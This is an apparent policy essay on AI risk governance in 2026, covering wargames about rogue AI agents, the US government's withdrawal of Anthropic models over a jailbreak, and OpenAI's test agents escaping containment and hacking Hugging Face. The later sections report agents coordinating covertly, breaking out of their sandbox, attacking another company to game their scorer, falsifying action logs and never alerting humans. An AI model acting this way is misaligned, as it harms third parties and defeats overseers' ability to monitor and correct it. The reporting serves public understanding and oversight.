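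AI makes it harder to identify an attacker, which was already difficult with ordinary hacking. The players wanted to know where the agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Answering one question may not help with the others. Investigators might recognise the model, but if it is open-weight, its developer may have had nothing to do with the attack. If they find the operator, they still need records of what that person told the system to do. Smith and colleagues note that the US government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about the agents' behaviour, and that most people with the skills to analyse a model work in private companies. If the records were in China, American investigators would need the Chinese government's help to get them, and they could not treat its denial as evidence of innocence, because a guilty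 government would also deny involvement.

Players in all four runs therefore wanted Washington and Beijing to set up a back channel before any crisis, though they did not come to trust China much more. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos.

Nobody in the exercise played China, so the players could decide that they needed Beijing's cooperation without having to win it or find out what Beijing would want in return. The exercise is good evidence that American officials would want to call Beijing once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible, but it did not test whether Chinese officials would answer the call or believe what they were told.

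Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A president could order these measures without accusing anyone, while investigators were still working.

### Orders that nobody could carry out

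In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that the attack might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable. Private companies own most of these machines, and some come from foreign manufacturers, so Washington would need the help of many firms at very short notice. Some players suggested building in physical off-switches, because attackers might disable a software switch. Others worried about civil rights and the security of the switches.

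The players had similar trouble with infrastructure. They wanted to unplug the most vulnerable systems before the agents reached them, but they did not know which ones those were, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Their ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a response. In two runs, the players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because civilians might also destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

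Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by this point. That is mostly a result of the script, which lets the agents spread around the world before anyone identifies them. The practical gaps are better evidence, because RAND chose many of the players for their knowledge of the agencies that would have to act. If former deputy secretaries do not know how the government would shut down a fleet of hacked vehicles, it may well have no plan for doing so.

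Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that the players wanted, and a halt to AI development is not among them. In all four runs, some players asked for a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. They may have been right, since human defenders would struggle to keep up with software that acts in seconds. But a rushed programme to build defensive AI would alarm officials in Beijing, who could not tell whether the new systems were only for defence, so a loss of control could speed up the race. However, the players had only two hours and a spreading emergency to contain, so the absence of a halt from the list is weak evidence of what a government would do in the months afterwards.

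### Games in which players can slow down

Robot Insurgency begins after control has failed. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop role-playing game that academics have been developing since 2019, players can act before that point. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes players taking the roles of governments and companies as AI becomes more powerful, and deciding how fast to develop it and when to deploy it.

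Players in simulations of an AI race rarely slowed down. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 games from 2020 to 2024. Players could delay deployment in almost all of them, but no team ever did so because of an imminent safety concern. Few games produced an agreement to slow down, and players often broke the agreements they made. Yet pausing often helped, which makes the situation look a lot like the prisoner's dilemma.

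The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests, because it comes from the recollections of three senior facilitators rather than a systematic count. People also tend to play games to win, and players suffer no real harm if they lose control of the AI. Real leaders might be more careful, though they would also face pressure from companies and voters that players do not. Western players were also less comfortable in the Chinese roles. If they played China as more reckless or more secretive than it is, the American players may have raced in response to a stereotype. The games took place before models had broken out of real test environments, so the dangers were more hypothetical for the players than they would be in late 2026.

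The non-profit AI Futures Project runs longer exercises based on *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI systems improve themselves until they surpass people by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler recounts a session with about a dozen people, whose roles included the president and the White House chief of staff. One man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which made it not malicious but willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The dice improve on a fixed script in one respect, because they reflect the uncertainty about whether a system will turn out to be misaligned.

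One participant compared two other sessions of this exercise, in which different governments were alarmed. In the first, a capable American administration feared losing control and led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, the capable and worried government was China's, which considered both a loss of control and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily. China had less compute and less influence abroad, so it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to stop. Even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support China's proposal.

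This adds to simpler models of a race, which often treat the two states as interchangeable. The state in the lead can offer to give up its lead, while the one behind can only offer to stop trying to catch up, which the leader may not value much. One game of each kind proves very little, though. The second began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one person involved thought China could have been bolder. The outcome of any such game also depends partly on what the organisers think would work, and these organisers have their own views about pausing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

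To find out what makes players slow down, organisers would have to change one thing at a time and compare the results. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Washington think tank ran this way in early 2023, as a randomised trial. The players, who had at least ten years of experience in national security, received different amounts of information about how far a rival power had built AI into its armed forces. Organisers of Robot Insurgency could similarly tell half the groups at the start that AI agents were responsible and leave the other half to suspect China. RAND has considered a similar design in which future players could identify the attacker quickly.

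### Whether a warning shot would change policy

Many people who expect leaders to ignore the danger for now hope that a warning shot will change the leaders' minds. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal the danger but not so serious that it is too late to respond. RAND's researchers partly agree. They think the effects of advanced AI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance, and that crises and specific incidents will probably shape American policy instead.

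Governments have sometimes acted quickly after a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis took place in October 1962, and by the following August, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents within five months. Individuals can change their minds even faster. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a first-person account by someone who had read about the danger for years but took it to heart only after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. However, this is only one person, who was already interested in AI safety and did not have to give anything up.

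There is also a good case that a warning shot would change little. Suppose a company catches its best model trying to copy itself to an outside computer. The logs show what the model did but not why, and staff can think of several harmless explanations, such as that it misread an instruction or imitated a story in its training data. The company has a strong reason to prefer a harmless explanation, because it relies on the model for income and research. So it retrains the model until the behaviour stops, which might remove the cause or only teach the model to hide the behaviour. Some employees want to shut the model down, but their colleagues answer that a less careful rival would then take the lead. The company gives officials in Washington a reassuring account, and officials in Beijing may not believe the story at all.

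This argument works best for incidents that happen inside a company and hurt nobody. It is much weaker for an attack that kills people in public, which no company could explain away. The exercises fit this distinction. No team delayed in Intelligence Rising, where players had only a safety concern to go on. In Robot Insurgency, where people had died and the culprit was confirmed, players considered extreme measures, but even they asked for better defences and more AI research.

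The nuclear precedents also suggest that leaders agree to talk more readily than to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground after 1963 and built thousands more warheads, and most countries with nuclear power kept it after Chernobyl. A warning shot might therefore produce an incident channel within months without slowing the race. To slow the race, it would also have to alarm both governments. The attack in Robot Insurgency struck worldwide, so Beijing had as much reason to act as Washington did. If a model escaped from a single American company, Chinese leaders could blame American carelessness and see no reason to slow their own developers.

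## Washington takes two American models off the market, June 2026

In the exercises, players who could delay an AI model almost never did. But in June 2026 the Trump administration, which had taken office promising not to interfere with the industry, made one American company withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a third. Officials worried more that hackers and foreign governments would use these models than that people would lose control of them.

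Their concern began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Under a programme called Glasswing, the company first gave the model to 12 American technology and finance firms and then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before hackers had similar tools (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

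### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their skill at computer attacks. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with officials. The order calls this a "voluntary framework" and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

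The order does not mention loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks. It also notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power that was binding on developers.

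### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system.

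At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not comply. Shortly after 5 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreigner could use either model. By about 10 p.m., the company had switched both models off for everyone.

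The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

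The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and compute for testing.

### How using a model became an export

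Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department enforces through detailed regulations. New rules usually take time because the department has to publish a draft and invite comments. To act immediately, it can notify a single company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

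The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let an engineer on a work visa use the models in its own offices, just as it did to serve a customer in Paris. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the only way to comply immediately was to cut off everyone, including Americans.

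The weak point in this argument is the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a customer sends Fable a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters or source code. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and had said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Lutnick also cited a provision about military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

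The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which might eventually give away the technology. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that individual answers count as technology if they help someone build tools for computer attacks. That theory would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.

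Anthropic obeyed the letter instead of fighting it in court. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. The government was therefore able to use a doubtful legal power to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people for nearly three weeks.

### Why cyber capability and foreign access moved officials

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days before the letter. The tests would cover computer attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The administration acted only on computer attacks.

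Officials found it easier to act on computer attacks than on loss of control because they had a specific demonstration of the attacks and could imagine the victims. The NSA and the Treasury already had staff whose job was to protect government networks and banks. Warnings about loss of control usually concern future systems, and no agency has a comparable duty to prevent it. Export law also gives the government power over foreign users, but no federal statute deals with a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

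Officials also had less reason to suspect that the warning was self-serving, because it came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the government restricted Anthropic's models. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic itself of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it.

Concern about China may have influenced the government more than the jailbreak did. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos, but Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls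 before Fable came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised this in its talks with the company about the jailbreak and the controls.

Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible explanation for the export controls, but it does not explain why the government soon restrained OpenAI as well. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, before the government restrained his company.

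### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI began with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

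In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer networks. OpenAI complied anyway, and the administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional, because it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the result as involuntary approval before release. Officials had created something close to a licensing system within five weeks of signing an order that disclaimed one.

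### The exemption for Chinese open-weight models

On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to leading AI companies. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Open-weight models from any country are exempt, but the exemption matters most for China, whose developers publish the strongest ones. The government had held back Fable and GPT-5.6, while Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July without American review.

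This is partly because a voluntary review before release works only if the developer hands over the model, and Washington has little influence over a developer in Beijing. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3. American testers instead examined it after its release. Domestic politics also mattered, because American technology companies had resisted action against Chinese open-weight models, many of which they use.

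Even so, the exemption gives companies that want to avoid review a reason to publish their models' parameters, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Fortune (2026) reports the opposite concern, that customers might avoid open models because the government has not approved them. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

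Despite the exemption, holding back American models can give defenders time to repair their software before anyone can download a model with similar abilities, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months at computer attacks. But withdrawing Fable also took a tool away from those defenders. And if Anthropic's tests were right, a Chinese model that anyone could run could find the particular flaws that alarmed officials.

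### Whether rivalry rules out restraint

The limits of June 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition with China makes restraint impossible. The administration imposed them on two of the country's leading AI companies despite the risk of helping Chinese developers, and it asked China for nothing in return. Critics warned of that risk at once, and RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, thought the limits threatened to slow American innovation and hand China a victory.

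Rivalry was one of the reasons for acting. In the race models, a state that holds back gives its rival a chance to catch up. But the export controls were meant to keep foreigners, including the Chinese, from using an American model, and they did not stop Anthropic from developing the next one. On 5 June, between the executive order and the withdrawal, Trump had signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The administration wanted to control who used frontier AI and had no apparent wish to slow its development.

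The episode disproves only the strongest version of the claim that rivalry limits restraint. An American president can stop a release within hours and will accept some commercial loss to do it. But the controls lasted less than three weeks, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The episode is much weaker evidence that a president would halt a training run for months because the model might escape control, since that would put the American lead at risk.

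According to a New York Times report relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the NSA asked the two companies in late 2026 to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret communications. It also asked them to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

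The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a pause could have served either purpose. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She favoured careful disclosure over slower research. This argument from rivalry applies more strongly here than it did to Fable. Withdrawing a model keeps it from foreign users, but pausing research does not stop Chinese researchers from finding the same weaknesses.

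### Bills in Congress and objections to a secret framework

Three proposals in Congress would replace these improvised powers with a law. None had passed by 4 December, when the newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

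The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, making the practice of June 2026 a legal duty. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A president with that power could keep a promise to Beijing to slow development, which existing law makes difficult. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Chinese open-weight models have been catching up with American ones in less time than that.

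Until Congress acts, companies have to follow a framework that the public cannot read. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other foreign governments. Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the NSA's test classified, since publishing it could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, but that does not explain why they also conceal who gets early access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also favours the large companies that have read the rules. A coalition from left and right has called for publication,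 and others have sued to force it, but The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to publish the framework.

The secrecy also weakens the American position with China. Around the start of September, Chinese state television argued that if Washington wants to talk about rules, it must first prove that they bind American companies equally (translated in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The United States had a good answer, because it had just restrained Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Moonshot alone, but officials could not show Beijing the rules without publishing them.

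## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Ten days after Fable 5 returned to the market, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. The Trump administration had acted against Anthropic in June because of what hackers might do with its models, but it took no comparable step against OpenAI, whose models had carried out an attack themselves.

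### The warnings before the break-in

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own in a separate closed environment. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from using its products for hacking. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release the government had limited in June, also took part.

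OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, describes several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and the next day staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

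On 8 July, the day the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, agents found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data and code.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had already gone to the police but did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its role only on 20 July, when investigators following up an alarm about separate activity in its own network found stolen Hugging Face credentials. It disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

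For a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible. Officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced a larger version of this problem. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Washington could not have told Beijing during that week who was responsible.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. This restraint was real but limited, since a month later the company was still preparing its next major model, Astra. On 19 July agents running on a relative of Astra had regained administrator access inside OpenAI's network, using keys that the earlier agents left behind.

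Other models had escaped before. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that OpenAI had shut down another internal system after it escaped its test environment. The company disclosed this the day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model got out during testing. A researcher found out when the model emailed him. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

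### What outside investigators concluded

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings the same day as the company's report. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments.

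According to early accounts, including OpenAI's, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

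The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers as well as the automatic scorer. But none of them alerted a human, as the newsletter ChinaTalk points out.

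OpenAI defined the scope of METR's work and had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and it had to use AI agents to read much of the material. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report argued that nobody should call such an investigation independent. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. The objection has some force regarding what the report leaves out. For example, OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope, so the account of the June warning is the company's own. The objection is less convincing as a reason to doubt METR's main findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI.

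### A loss of control or a badly designed test

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which probably had no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to break into other systems during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. On this view, OpenAI also contributed to the incident by removing the usual safeguards and failing to secure the test environment.

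Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, also puts much of the blame on poor containment. She told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their most important systems from the internet.

However, OpenAI's evidence suggests that better containment would not remove the cause. The research model became more inclined to probe and exploit its surroundings as training went on, because training sometimes rewarded it for doing so. That tendency is misalignment, whatever one thinks of the test. Impossible tasks are not especially rare either, because OpenAI says it trains models on too many problems to ensure that each one can be solved in the intended way. The hundredfold improvement is encouraging for customers, but it comes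 from preliminary experiments and applies to safeguards that the company had chosen not to use in its own research. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one.

Whether the incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. It fits "deviation", the mildest grade of loss of control that Stix and colleagues propose, because the damage was limited and people could repair it. It was not severe enough to meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

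The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, but OpenAI should not be credited with stopping the attack. It could have shut the agents down at any time but did not know that it needed to, and its repairs in early July had failed within days. The incident was a small loss of control, caused partly by a badly designed test. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

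### Disclosure rules and the AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. Booth explains that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to disclose incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. New York's law was not yet in force. California's also covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but the break-in did neither. A regulator might have tried to use another clause, on models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the danger was great enough.

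Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

OpenAI's openness is weak evidence of how companies would behave if they could keep an incident quiet. OpenAI could hardly have hidden this one, because by 20 July Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The warnings of May and June, which involved no known outside victim, became public only later, as part of the investigation into the attack.

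On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a company to slow or stop a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime. In a press release from Lieu's office, the sponsors also cited the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, when the government had "to awkwardly use an export law". The bill would give the government a power designed for the purpose.

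The bill is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack. Reportable incidents include a system pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The bill also applies only to systems that companies offer to others and that brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

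A lawyer could reply that the agents were no longer being tested once they were inside another company's systems, and that GPT-5.6 was a commercial product. The mismatch probably arose because the sponsors wrote the bill first. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew of its role in the incident. The incident did help the sponsors promote the bill.

Two other House bills come closer to covering what happened. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in June, includes near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The original text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt.

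| Law or bill | Status in late July 2026 | Relevant reporting threshold | Would it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Loss of control that kills or injures someone; catastrophic harm | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Unintended goals, concealment, ten deaths or $100 million in damage, all outside testing | Open to dispute |
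| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced | Includes near misses | Possibly |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | Loss of control of a frontier model | Probably |

A government power to order shutdowns would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had a working off-switch on 27 June, but its staff saw no reason to use it. The government could have overruled them only if someone had reported the first alarm, when no outsider had been harmed. Rules on reporting near misses would therefore have been more useful than a power to order shutdowns.

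The bill's critics also worry about who would control the switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the power would go to an administration already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and could become a political weapon. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was telling American diplomats to play down foreign fears of such a switch. In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

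### The White House looks at controls

A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees and argued that the incident showed why government agencies should test models before release. The same week, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned policymakers not to act on "science fiction" fears that could weaken America's competitive position, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

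Huang was in the Oval Office on 29 July when a reporter asked Trump whether he was considering new controls. "We're looking at controls," Trump replied (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). He added he did not want to restrict American companies so much that they fell behind China, which he said had "virtually no controls".

Trump was wrong about China in general, because it has checks on public AI services. But the incident raised the question of how companies should control models inside their own research systems, and neither country had strict rules on this that could have put it at a disadvantage.

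The voluntary framework the administration showed AI companies on 4 August did not fill this gap, because it deals with access to models before their release and OpenAI had never planned to release the model that led the attack. Senate Democrats were complaining at the time that the administration's approach to AI lacked clarity (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

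At the Black Hat security conference that month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross favoured a network of contacts between government and industry that could adapt after each incident, rather than rules written by the government alone, according to CyberScoop (2026). PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that by mid-September Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but had given no details, and that he attributed warnings about its speed to unnamed "negative forces".

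Unlike in June, when Anthropic's models were withdrawn, the administration let OpenAI decide what to shut down and for how long, even though OpenAI's models had attacked a real company. This was partly because export controls can keep a model from foreign customers, and the research model had no customers. OpenAI had also stopped using the model before Trump spoke. The administration's better relations with OpenAI may have helped, though it had restrained OpenAI too in June.

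The White House did not even require companies to report escapes. This is harder to explain, because reporting would have burdened companies little and given China no advantage. Trump spoke as if any control would slow American companies down. The race with China may have discouraged even measures that would not have affected the race.

### Beijing's coverage of an American accident

Chinese state media gave the incident prominent and mostly sober coverage. ChinaTalk's survey of the reaction describes a long article on 29 August in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology. It drew on the OpenAI and METR reports, which both organisations had also released in Chinese. The article raised the question of how developers could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from making the danger worse by working together, but it did not discuss what the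 Chinese government should do.

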